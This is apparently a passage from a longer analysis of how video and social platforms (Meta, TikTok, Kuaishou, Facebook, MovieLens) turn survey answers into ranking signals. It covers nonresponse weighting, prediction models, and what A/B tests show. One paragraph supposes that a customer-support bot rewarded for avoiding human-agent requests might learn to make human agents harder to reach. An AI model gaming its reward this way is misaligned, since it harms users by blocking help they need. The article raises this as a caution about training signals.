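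In an October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the measure as a fix for signals that fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The abstract of the published version mentions only whether people return to the platform, a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. A feed trained on these answers learns to bring people back, and it serves their preferences only to the extent that they come back for things they want.

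A platform could ask the same viewer both whether they expect to return and whether they would like to, then measure how often the answers differ. The Meta study can't show this for individual videos, because its three surveys ran separately. If many people said they expected to return but would rather not, the videos they had just watched would be a good place to look for cliffhangers and other content that hooks people.

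### Stated interests and what people read

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating the preferences people express through settings and controls, where available, as the most robust guide to long-term value. But few people use these controls, and defaults strongly affect what the settings show. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 internal Meta document about the option to hide like counts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, compared with 35% who left it on when it was on by default.

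Even people who state their interests often read something else. In February 2018, Wittenberg and colleagues asked American adults whether they preferred Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, and compared the answers of about 3,350 of them with their web browsing over the previous month. They scored each news site from liberal to conservative, based on the politics of the Facebook users who shared it. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions), the visits of people who preferred Fox News and those of people who preferred MSNBC had an overlap of 0.64. Only 64% of the people with the most conservative news diets named Fox News as their preference, and 66% of those with the most liberal diets named MSNBC.

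When the researchers later let half the participants choose which of the three sources to read, most picked the one they had named. Stated preferences therefore predicted choices within the survey better than they predicted what people read at home. A platform that tests a new question only against other survey answers could overestimate the question's accuracy.

The browsing data are imperfect too. They mostly cover desktop computers, and they miss what people watch on television, including Fox News and MSNBC. Someone who watches Fox every evening but reads Yahoo News at work would look like a moderate.

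*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), an audit of a mobile news app, compares the categories people said they were interested in with the ones they clicked on over six months. For 77% of the 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. When Park randomly shuffled the lists of interests among users, the figure was still 62%, because many people share the same few popular interests.

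Park also compared each user's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories, using a measure called Jaccard overlap:

overlap = number of categories on both lists / number of categories on either list

If someone names politics, science and health but mostly clicks on politics, crime and celebrities, the two lists have one category in common out of five in total, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The median overlap in the study was also 0.2. The mean was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

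The low average makes the match look worse than it is. A person who names ten interests can't score above 0.3, even if all three of their most-clicked categories are among them. Many users had also clicked on very few articles, and the mean among those with at least ten clicks was 0.31. But people could edit their interests at any time, and the app kept only the latest version, so some of the agreement may come from people updating their lists to fit what they had been reading.

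Clicks don't show that the stated interests were wrong, either. About 65% of the clicks came from headline sections, where a big story can attract people with no special interest in its subject. Clicks from the category pages, which people open to look for a subject, matched their profiles better. Someone who lists science but never clicks on it may have lost interest or may have seen few science stories worth opening. The app could ask them whether to drop science from their profile or show them more of it.

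## Turning a few survey answers into a ranking score

A feed has to score every candidate video for every user, but hardly any of these pairs have a survey answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video app Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that people click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which gives at most one answer per 10,000 views.

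Platforms estimate the missing answers with a survey prediction model. Meta's question about returning, which it tested on its video feed, is a good example because Bakhshi and colleagues published most of the procedure. They call the measure Retentive Relevance.

### Asking about skipped videos too

Meta collected 63,708 survey answers between December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared at random, even after skipped videos. The researchers sampled active and less active users separately so that both were represented.

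Including skipped videos can change survey results a great deal. Suppose a feed shows a video to 1,000 people, of whom 300 watch it and 700 skip it. If 80% of the watchers would approve of it but only 10% of the skippers would, a survey of watchers gives 80% approval, while a survey of everyone gives 31%. The feed has to choose the video before it knows who will skip it, so 31% is the more useful figure. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it leaves out quick skips. This has an advantage, because someone who left after one second can hardly judge the video's quality, although they can say they don't want more like it.

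### Correcting for who answers

A platform that surveys users at random still can't control who answers, and the resulting nonresponse bias doesn't shrink as the survey gets bigger. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a paper on Meta's free software for correcting surveys, gives the example of the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that polled 10 million people before the 1936 presidential election. About 2.4 million replied, and the magazine predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won easily. The mailing list left out many poorer voters, but research suggests the main problem was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

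The usual correction gives more weight to answers from people who seldom answer. In this invented example, a platform surveys two groups of equal size:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who answer | 800 (8%) | 200 (2%) |
| Answers that approve | 640 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
| Weight of each answer | 1/0.08 = 12.5 | 1/0.02 = 50 |

Of the 1,000 answers, 720 approve, so the raw average is 72%. But frequent users supplied four-fifths of the answers and are only half of the people asked. Each of their answers stands for 12.5 people, and each answer from an occasional user stands for 50. The corrected average is:

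(12.5 × 640 + 50 × 80) / (12.5 × 800 + 50 × 200) = 12,000 / 20,000 = 60%

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because much of it now depends on 200 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 20,000² / 625,000 = 640, so the 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 640 unweighted ones.

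Grouping people by many traits at once makes the groups too small. A team can instead train a model to estimate each person's chance of answering and calculate the person's weight from it. Bakhshi and colleagues did this using age, region, time on the platform, and how much people watched and engaged. Their method chooses the estimates partly so that the weighted respondents resemble the whole population on these traits. After weighting, the remaining differences were all below 0.1 standard deviations. They also trimmed extreme values to stop a few people from dominating the results.

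### What weighting cannot fix

The correction assumes that answers are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded traits, those who answer have the same opinions, on average, as those who don't. It also requires every kind of person to have some chance of answering. If nobody over 70 answers, for example, weighting the other responses can't recover that group's views.

Suppose the assumption fails among the 10,000 occasional users in the example. 8,000 of them approve, but only 1% of those answer because they see no reason to say so. The other 2,000 are annoyed, and 6% of them answer. The platform receives 80 approvals and 120 complaints, exactly as in the table, so it can't detect the failure from the survey data. True approval is 80% in both groups, so the corrected figure of 60% is further from the truth than the raw 72%.

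People's opinions of things affect whether they rate them. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) analysed a 2006 study of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast, an internet radio service where listeners could rate songs. Of 5,400 users, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved and 78% songs they hated, but only about a third said they very often rated songs they felt neutral about. The users then rated ten songs chosen at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer than among the ratings they had volunteered earlier, though this is partly because listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked.

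The bias may be smaller for pop-up surveys than for ratings people volunteer. But Meta's weights wouldn't correct for it, because they depend on traits of the person and not on the video. If someone answers only after videos that delight or infuriate them, all their answers get the same weight.

A platform could look for this bias by offering a random set of users a small reward for answering. If the extra people who answer have different opinions from the usual respondents with the same traits, the weights haven't fully corrected the bias. Weighting also doesn't fix errors caused by badly worded questions or careless taps.

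### Predicting the missing answers

Next, the engineers turn the answers into training labels. Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" to return as positive, and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. They dropped the neutral answers because including them lowered the model's AUC by 2.3%. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

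When neutral answers are dropped, the model predicts only how likely the remaining answers are to be positive. Suppose 100 people answer a survey about a bland video, and 8 say they are likely to return for more like it, 2 say they are unlikely to, and 90 say neither. Without the neutral answers, 80% of the video's answers are positive. A livelier video with 70 positive answers and 30 negative ones scores 70%. The model would learn to rank the bland video first, even though far fewer people said they would return for more. A team could check for this by training a second model to predict neutral answers and seeing which highly ranked videos are likely to get them.

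The prediction model itself is a logistic regression, which uses the same curve as the reward model described earlier:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)))

Here p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, the x's are the inputs, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The inputs include the platform's existing engagement predictions, recent engagement rates, information about the video, the user's interactions with content, and signs of negative feedback.

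For example, suppose a model has two inputs with invented weights. The predicted chance that the user finishes the video has a weight of 3, the predicted chance that they press "not interested" has a weight of −20, and b is −1. If the two chances are 0.8 and 0.01, the sum is 2.4 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.2, so p is 0.77. If the chance of "not interested" rises to 0.08, the sum falls to −0.2 and p falls to 0.45.

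The training formula that Bakhshi and colleagues give counts every answer equally, so they may have used the nonresponse weights only to analyse the survey. Leaving the weights out of training matters less if the prediction model's inputs include each person's group. In the earlier example, a model with that input could learn to predict 80% for frequent users and 40% for occasional ones without any weights. A model without it would predict 72% for everyone, or 60% if the engineers weighted the answers. Real models fall somewhere in between, because they have only some of the relevant inputs and learn the effects of those inputs more accurately for people who answer often.

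### How TikTok weights reluctant users

TikTok uses the weights in training. *USM* ("Unbiased Survey Modeling"; Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys in the app's main feed. One asks whether people liked a video. The other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, offers reasons such as sexual or hateful content. A neural network learns to predict the answers.

A second network, the survey-submit model, uses information about the person and the video to predict whether the person will answer a survey. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. Each answer then gets a weight of 1 divided by its predicted chance of being submitted, so an answer with a 5% chance counts 20 times. Because the chance can differ from video to video, this can correct some of the bias that Meta's person-level weights miss, but only bias that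 can be detected from the recorded inputs.

With the weights, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766 for the liking survey and from 0.785 to 0.796 for the suitability survey. The gains were often larger among people least likely to answer. In the quarter with the lowest predicted chance of answering, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855 for liking and from 0.672 to 0.697 for suitability.

Calibration, which compares the average prediction with the average answer, improved less consistently. Predictions of sexual-content complaints went from 15% too high to 2% too high, but predictions for the liking survey only went from 6% too high to 5% too low. Everyone in these tests answered a survey, even the reluctant quarter, so the tests can't show how well the model predicts the views of people who never answer.

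In A/B tests, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers that reported sexual content by 1.44% and the share that called a video inappropriate by 3.53%. When Yu and colleagues also applied the weights to the test results, the drop in reports of sexual content grew to 3.9%. They take this as confirmation that the method works, but a larger effect isn't evidence that the weights are right. If the weights are right, the larger drop means that reluctant users benefited more than eager ones.

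Large weights also magnify careless answers. If someone who almost never responds taps a random option to dismiss the survey, the model may count that tap 200 times. Yu and colleagues list random answers as a problem they have yet to solve.

### Boosting and demoting videos

TikTok adds each predicted answer to the ranking score with its own weight, as X does with predicted likes and replies. Meta's test instead left most of the score alone and adjusted it only when the prediction was fairly confident:

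final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

The base score is what the video would have had without the survey, and α and β are constants that the engineers tune. Bakhshi and colleagues don't publish their values, so suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.5. For three videos with invented base scores, the calculation is:

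| Video | Base score | Predicted chance (p) | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.58 |

The adjustments reverse the order. If the base scores had been 6.0, 5.5 and 4.8, the same adjustments would have left the order unchanged, so it is hard to judge the effect of α and β without knowing how far apart the base scores usually are.

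Every video that qualifies for the boost gets the same amount, so a video with a prediction of 0.77 gets as much as one at 0.99, while one at 0.75 gets none. The demotion starts at zero and grows as the prediction falls, so a small prediction error near 0.38 does little harm.

The researchers chose 0.76 because 80% of the predictions above it were correct. For demotions they accepted 60%, so people said they would return for about 40% of the videos below 0.38. If the researchers left neutral answers out of these checks, as they did in training, the true shares of correct predictions are lower. For example, if 100 boosted videos had clear answers and another 25 had neutral ones, people would have said they were likely to return for 80 of the 125, or 64%.

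### How engagement gets back in

Predicted answers are often a poor guide to real ones. Cunningham and colleagues write that one platform at the industry workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the two. Squaring this gives 0.04, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

A weak correlation can still be useful to a feed that makes billions of choices. Suppose people approve of half of all videos, and a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with approval sorts the videos into two equal piles. People would approve of 60% of the videos in the better pile and 40% in the worse one. Part of the remaining variation is unpredictable, since the same person may rate the same video differently on another day.

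But an average correlation can hide large differences. Several platforms at the workshop had found that a single model worked better for some users than for others, and better for some kinds of content than for others (cats and politics, for instance). Cunningham and colleagues suggest collecting extra answers where the model does badly.

A bigger worry is that the model's inputs are largely measures of engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's answers had little in common with any single engagement signal, and argue that the survey therefore adds new information. But the feed uses predicted answers rather than the answers themselves, and the predictions can only distinguish between videos that differ in the model's inputs. Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels likewise takes the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs.

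Suppose a platform asks whether videos were worth people's time. People say yes to 78% of the videos that the feed predicts they will finish. One in ten of those videos is a cliffhanger, and people say yes to only 30% of the cliffhangers. If none of the model's inputs distinguish cliffhangers from the other videos, it predicts the average, 78%, for all of them, and every cliffhanger would get the full boost under Meta's thresholds.

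Engineers can find such errors by comparing predicted and actual answers for each kind of video. Here the comparison would reveal the error on cliffhangers, where the prediction is 78% and the actual rate is 30%. Adding an input that identifies cliffhangers would fix the problem. They can also compare the survey model's ranking with a ranking by predicted watch time. If the two are almost the same, the survey is adding very little.

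An input can also predict the answer well and still be unsafe to use. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot that asks users whether it solved their problem, a question most of them ignore. The developers predicted the missing answers, and training on these predictions worked better than training on the real answers alone. But they refused to use one strong predictor, whether the user had asked for a human agent, because they thought such requests resulted from a bad experience. A bot rewarded for avoiding these requests might learn to make human agents harder to reach. Similarly, if a survey model learns that satisfied people seldom press "not interested", a team could raise predicted satisfaction by hiding the button.

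### Predicting returns and causing them

Retentive Relevance is meant to bring people back, so Bakhshi and colleagues first tested whether the answers predicted who would return the next day. They counted someone as returning only if they watched more than a minimal number of videos. Their starting model already knew about each person's past 28 days, their activity that day, the video and their response to it. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time:

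| Model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With the answer about returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With "interest matching" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. An answer about one video was surprisingly predictive, given that the model already had a month of behaviour data, perhaps because it reflects something about the person, such as a habit of opening the app every day.

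Knowing that wouldn't help to rank videos. If the model predicts 0.8 for everything a habitual user sees, every video gets the same boost of 0.10 and the order doesn't change. The answers are useful for ranking only if they differ between videos for the same person. The researchers could test this by surveying people about several videos each and comparing every answer with that person's own average. The prediction test also used people's real answers, whereas the feed has to use estimates.

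The A/B test is better evidence of what the ranking change does. It ran for 14 days, and its results included:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The paper is inconsistent about units. The heading of its results table gives the changes in percent, but the caption and the text call them percentage points. Percent makes more sense, at least for sessions per user, which is a count and can't change by percentage points. It also fits the "not interested" rate better. If people press that button on 1% of videos, the rate can fall by 2.6%, to 0.974%, but not by 2.6 percentage points.

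Read this way, the gain is only about one extra session for every 3,300, and the margin of error is almost as large as the gain itself. A platform with a billion sessions a day would gain about 300,000, which may be worthwhile, but the effect is far smaller than the five-point improvement in predicting returns might suggest. Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes, so it isn't clear how many other measures stayed the same. They also acknowledge that two weeks can't establish long-run value to users.

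The fall in complaints, which is much larger than the gain in sessions, suggests that people saw fewer videos they disliked. But the prediction model's inputs include signs of negative feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from giving those signs more influence over the ranking rather than from the survey answers. Meta could check this by adding a third group to the test, with a model that has the same inputs but learns to predict "not interested" presses instead of survey answers. If complaints fell just as much in that group, Meta could have reduced them without a survey.

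## What happened when platforms put survey answers into ranking

Meta tested its survey question about returning by comparing a feed that used predicted survey answers with the same feed without them. This test can't show how a recommender trained mainly on what people say compares with one trained on what they do. The best evidence on that comparison comes from MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations.

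### Ratings against actions on MovieLens

*Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 experiment in which 1,508 MovieLens users took part for at least a month. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of six recommenders, with about 250 users each. Two used the same form of collaborative filtering and differed only in what they learned to predict. One predicted how many stars a user would give a film. The other predicted whether the user would take a positive action, which meant opening the film's details, adding it to a wishlist or rating it four stars or more. Negative actions were ratings of 3.5 stars or less and clicks on "not interested".

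| Measure over one month | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Browsing-page views per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Browsing-page views with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Training on actions produced much more engagement than training on ratings by most measures, although the number of visits didn't change significantly. But negative actions increased by a larger percentage than positive ones. Front pages drew a positive action 3.7 times as often as a negative one with the rating-trained recommender, but only 2.8 times as often with the action-trained one. People who browsed more also tended to be less satisfied, so some of the extra browsing may have been people looking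 for something better.

The difference in satisfaction wasn't statistically significant. But with about 60 answers per recommender, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so either method might be noticeably better.

The experiment also didn't cleanly compare stated with revealed preference, because a high rating counted as a positive action. High ratings made up 47% of the positive actions recorded, and clicks and wishlist additions made up the rest. A bigger difference between the recommenders may be which films they learned from. One learned from films people had rated, and the other from every film the site had shown them, including those they ignored. The earlier example of four videos involved a similar choice between the share of viewers who are glad they watched and the number of glad viewers per showing. Zhao and colleagues cite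 a similar argument from Netflix, that people may want to watch a film they wouldn't rate highly.

A third recommender combined the two predictions and kept adjusting their weights to get more positive actions. Its users viewed the front page as often as those with the action-trained version, but they didn't browse significantly more than those with the rating-trained one. They still took many more negative actions.

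Zhao and colleagues also trained a recommender on whether people came back within a week. Its users didn't visit significantly more often, and they took a negative action on 4.1% of front-page views, twice the rate for the rating-trained version. Their average satisfaction was the lowest of the six groups, at 2.62, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect their model was too simple to connect a session's films with a later visit.

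### Facebook Reels and "match your interests"

Meta had been using rules of thumb to guess which videos on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, matched people's interests. It checked these guesses by asking users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and then trained a model to predict their answers.

Three measures improved. Precision, the share of predicted matches that were real ones, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all videos it classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. If Meta tested both methods on the same answers, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. For 1,000 surveyed videos, the results would be roughly:

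| | Rules of thumb | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly predicted matches | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The rules of thumb were slightly less accurate than predicting that no video ever matched, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The survey model was more accurate than either, but more than a third of the matches it predicted were wrong.

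Meta gives videos with high predictions a modest boost and demotes those with low ones. It also uses the model earlier, when the system selects candidate videos to rank. A change to the ranking score can't help a video that was never selected.

In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If the 5.4% is a relative change and 39% of ratings were high before, about 41% were high afterwards. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved, but doesn't give the size of that gain or the length of the test.

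The ratings improved partly because Meta scored the test with the same question whose answers the model had learned to predict. They show that the model can change how people answer that question about their feed. Asking a different question, or the same one a day later, would be a more independent check.

The rise in engagement is harder to interpret. People may engage more when videos match their interests, but the survey model takes the feed's existing engagement predictions as inputs, so it may also have given those predictions more influence. Meta reports that the feed showed more niche videos and fewer generically popular ones. This makes the first explanation more likely, because extra weight on engagement would more likely have promoted popular videos.

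### Kuaishou's separate branch for survey answers

Kuaishou had at most one survey answer per 10,000 video views. If its system learned from these answers in the same way as from other data, they would have almost no influence. Engineers could count each answer a thousand times, but then a few careless answers could disrupt the whole model.

Li and colleagues therefore built a ranking model with two branches on a shared base. The main branch learns from behaviour, and the survey branch learns from answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can reply "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain".

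The system stores what it learns from the surveys in a small add-on to the base, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, an add-on might adjust a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the base using two thin tables with 16,000 numbers in total. The main branch can use the add-on's output, but behaviour data can't change the add-on, and survey answers can't change the base through the survey branch.

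The engineers then use a version of direct preference optimization, a method for training AI assistants on pairs of answers, to bring the main branch closer to the survey answers. For each pair of videos, one that satisfied a user and one that didn't, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(m₊/s₊) − log(m₋/s₋)])

Here m is the main branch's score for a video and s is the survey branch's score. The plus sign marks the satisfying video, the minus sign marks the other, and σ is the reward model's curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the main branch scores the satisfying video 0.5 and the other 0.6, while the survey branch scores them 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is 0.738. If the main branch's scores change to 0.7 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.700, so training favours that change.

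The usual version of the method takes s from a frozen copy of an earlier model. Kuaishou takes it from the survey branch instead, because that branch keeps learning from new answers.

Kuaishou orders the live feed using only the main branch's score. At TikTok and Meta, predicted survey answers adjust the ranking score directly, but at Kuaishou they influence it only through training. This makes it harder for anyone, including Kuaishou's managers, to tell how much watch time the company gives up for viewer satisfaction.

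In tests on past data from one part of the app, the video the model ranked first had satisfied the user in 47.7% of cases, compared with 43.8% for an ordinary ranking model that also learned from the survey answers.

Li and colleagues then ran a seven-day A/B test on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic, covering two parts of the app:

| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
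| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos viewed | +0.634% | +0.840% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

The gain in retention is tiny. If the measure counts the days people use the app each week, and the average is five, the gain is about two extra days of use a week for every 1,000 people. Watch time rose more than ten times as much in percentage terms. The researchers interpret the extra time as a sign of sustained value, but a week is too short to show that, and watch time is one of the signals they set out to correct.

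The questionnaire appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so a ranking change that keeps people watching longer also changes which views the survey covers. This further complicates the satisfaction results, which may now include some videos that people would previously have skipped before the question appeared.

Li and colleagues show that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less with those they called unsatisfying, and they present this as evidence that the survey works. Some agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, but the survey's value depends on the cases where they differ, because if the answers always matched behaviour, the platform wouldn't need them.

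### "Worth your time" and misinformation

Facebook said in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020) that its ranking models could include survey results on whether people found a post worth their time. The company didn't publish its most informative survey results, which became public through leaks and journalism.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

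People often say that false stories were worth their time, but adding survey predictions to the ranking can still reduce misinformation, even if the survey can't distinguish true posts from false ones. Suppose a false post has an engagement score of 10 and two true posts score 8 each. The predicted "worth your time" rate is 0.5 for the false post and 0.3 and 0.7 for the true posts, which also average 0.5. The false post comes first if the feed ranks by engagement alone. If the feed adds 20 times the predicted rate to each engagement score, the false post gets 20 points and the true posts get 14 and 22, so a true post comes first. The survey raises posts that engagement had undervalued, and these displace the most engaging posts, which are more often false.

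If this is what happened at Facebook, other signals unrelated to engagement might have worked as well. A team could test this by comparing the survey term with a random one that shifts the order of posts by a similar amount.

### "Bad for the world" and fewer visits

Facebook also asked people whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". A team trained a model to predict the "bad" answers and demoted the posts it identified, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a *New York Times* report based partly on internal documents.

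In early tests, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman told the newspaper that Facebook never made a change to News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

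Roose and colleagues don't report how much sessions fell. The drop also doesn't show that people preferred a feed with more of these posts, because some may have been returning out of habit or anger. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they don't like it.

On the other hand, the question wasn't about what people want to see. Someone might call a report of a massacre "bad for the world", meaning the event, and still want to read it. A model trained on such answers could demote important news, and people who missed that news would have a good reason to visit less. To separate these explanations, the team could also have asked whether people wanted to see the demoted posts.

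A later test suggests that Facebook could improve survey answers without training on them. According to internal documents from 2022 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook used light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X that removes a post from the feed, to predict whether a person would dislike a post, and added the prediction to the ranking. "Worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and answers that posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

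Users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yu and colleagues warn that recommenders tend to neglect negative feedback because it is scarce. Facebook's result suggests that even this small amount can capture much of what people would say in a survey. It also makes it more plausible that complaints fell in Meta's test of its question about returning partly because the model's inputs included negative feedback.

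### What the platforms' own experts concluded

By the early 2020s, platforms commonly used predicted survey answers in ranking. A 2019 paper by Zhe Zhao and others described how YouTube used a neural network to predict survey responses and ranked videos partly by those predictions. In 2021, Cristos Goodrow of YouTube explained that the company used the responses it received to predict how everyone else would respond. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a paper from Google, describes a large recommender that combines predicted satisfaction with predicted engagement.

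The workshop behind the 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues was held to pool such knowledge. Its eighteen participants spent eight hours discussing a list of propositions about ranking. They spoke off the record, and the paper sets out the public evidence for each proposition they agreed on. Five of the seven platforms said they already used predicted survey answers.

Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey prediction models correlated with long-term retention, while other models did not. The result depended on the wording of the question, whether the platform counted views or sessions, and the period it measured. Cunningham and colleagues add that they "do not know of any clear public evidence on this point".

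This is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that platforms can increase retention by asking people what they want to see. The participants had access to experiments that outsiders can't see, so their opinion deserves some weight. But a correlation between predicted answers and retention doesn't show that ranking by those predictions causes people to stay, because loyal users may give higher ratings.

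Since then, Kuaishou and Meta have published small retention gains from A/B tests, which are better evidence of cause and effect. The tests with a stated length ran for one or two weeks, so they provide little evidence about long-term effects.

### Retention decides what gets launched and published

Apart from the MovieLens findings, nearly all of these results come from the companies that built the systems. The companies chose which results to publish, and most of those came from changes they had decided to keep.

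This selection can make satisfaction and retention look related when they aren't. Suppose a company tests four changes. One raises both satisfaction and retention, one raises only satisfaction, one raises only retention, and one lowers both. The two measures are unrelated across the four tests. But if the company launches only the change that raised both, and then publishes a paper about it, readers will see one experiment in which they rose together. The "bad for the world" demotion seems to have raised only satisfaction, and the public learned about it from journalists.

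Selection also exaggerates small gains. Suppose companies test 200 changes that have no effect on sessions, each as precisely as Meta tested its question about returning. About five will show a statistically significant gain by luck, and those five gains will average about 0.03%, the same as the gain Meta reported. Meta's gain in sessions may still be real, but it would be more convincing if Meta had repeated the test on new users. The drop in complaints was much too large to be chance.

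The filter can also reject good changes. Like Facebook's penalties on clickbait, a survey term could lower metrics at first and raise them later, so a two-week test would reject it. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, said in an interview that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*). He also said that engagement terms still dominated ranking.

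A platform could reduce these problems by announcing its survey experiments in advance and publishing all the results, including those of changes it dropped. It could also keep a holdout group whose ranking leaves out the survey term for a year or more. The most useful results would come from changes that raised satisfaction and lowered retention, because they would show how much retention a company has to give up to follow what its users say.

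### How a survey that can't predict return can still increase it

Two of Meta's findings seem to conflict. Bakhshi and colleagues found that knowing someone's answer to the question about matching interests didn't significantly improve predictions of whether they would return the next day. Yet Meta says ranking Reels by predicted answers to the same question improved retention.

Both can be true, because one answer concerns a single video and a ranking change affects everything a person watches. Suppose someone watches 100 videos a day, and each extra video that matches their interests raises their chance of returning by 0.01 percentage points. People whose surveyed video matched would be only 0.01 points more likely to return than otherwise similar people whose surveyed video didn't. If about 60% of people return on a typical day, researchers would need roughly 380 million answers in each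 group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and Meta had 58,872 answers to the question.

Suppose a new ranking gives each person ten more matching videos a day. Their chance of returning rises from 60% to 60.1%, the same change as in the earlier A/B test example. Detecting this change takes about 3.8 million people per group, which is feasible in a test the size of the Reels one, which had more than 10 million users.

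The example assumes that the answer gives no information about the other 99 videos. Someone whose surveyed video matched probably saw other matching videos that day, so the answers should predict return a little better than the example suggests. The effect could still easily be too small for Meta's survey to detect.

This shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that better matching caused the gain in retention. The change to Reels also altered which candidates the feed considered, and the survey model may have given more influence to signals the platform already had. Meta could investigate by randomly assigning users to several groups with different weights on the survey prediction, keeping the rest of the system the same. If the prediction is useful, retention should rise with the weight, at least at first. Meta could also add the control group suggested for its question about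 returning, whose ranking would use the same inputs but no survey answers.

The same arithmetic helps explain why it is hard to train a recommender directly on return visits, as the MovieLens researchers tried to do. If each recommendation changes the chance of a return by a hundredth of a percentage point, its effect is very hard to detect among the other reasons people come back. A survey answer, by contrast, refers to a particular video, so a system can learn from it which videos to show, even when the company wants to increase retention.

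## Asking for reflective judgments about a feed

The surveys that platforms put into ranking ask for a quick reaction to one video. A platform that wants to train on reflective preferences needs judgments people make after some thought, and those take more effort to give. It can collect them in at least five ways:

| Method | What the person does | Cost to the person | How the answer reaches the ranking |
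|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice | Rates how much they would ideally like to see each of several items | A few minutes, once | A model predicts ideal ratings for new items |
| Hindsight | Judges items a day or more after seeing them | A short survey and some remembering | The answers become training labels, like other survey answers |
| Reflection while scrolling | Answers occasional questions about what they are watching | A few seconds, many times | The answers refine a description of what the person wants, and software compares new videos with it |
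| Written instructions | Types what they want more or less of | A sentence, plus noticing that one is needed | A language model interprets the text, and the feed shows more or fewer matching posts |
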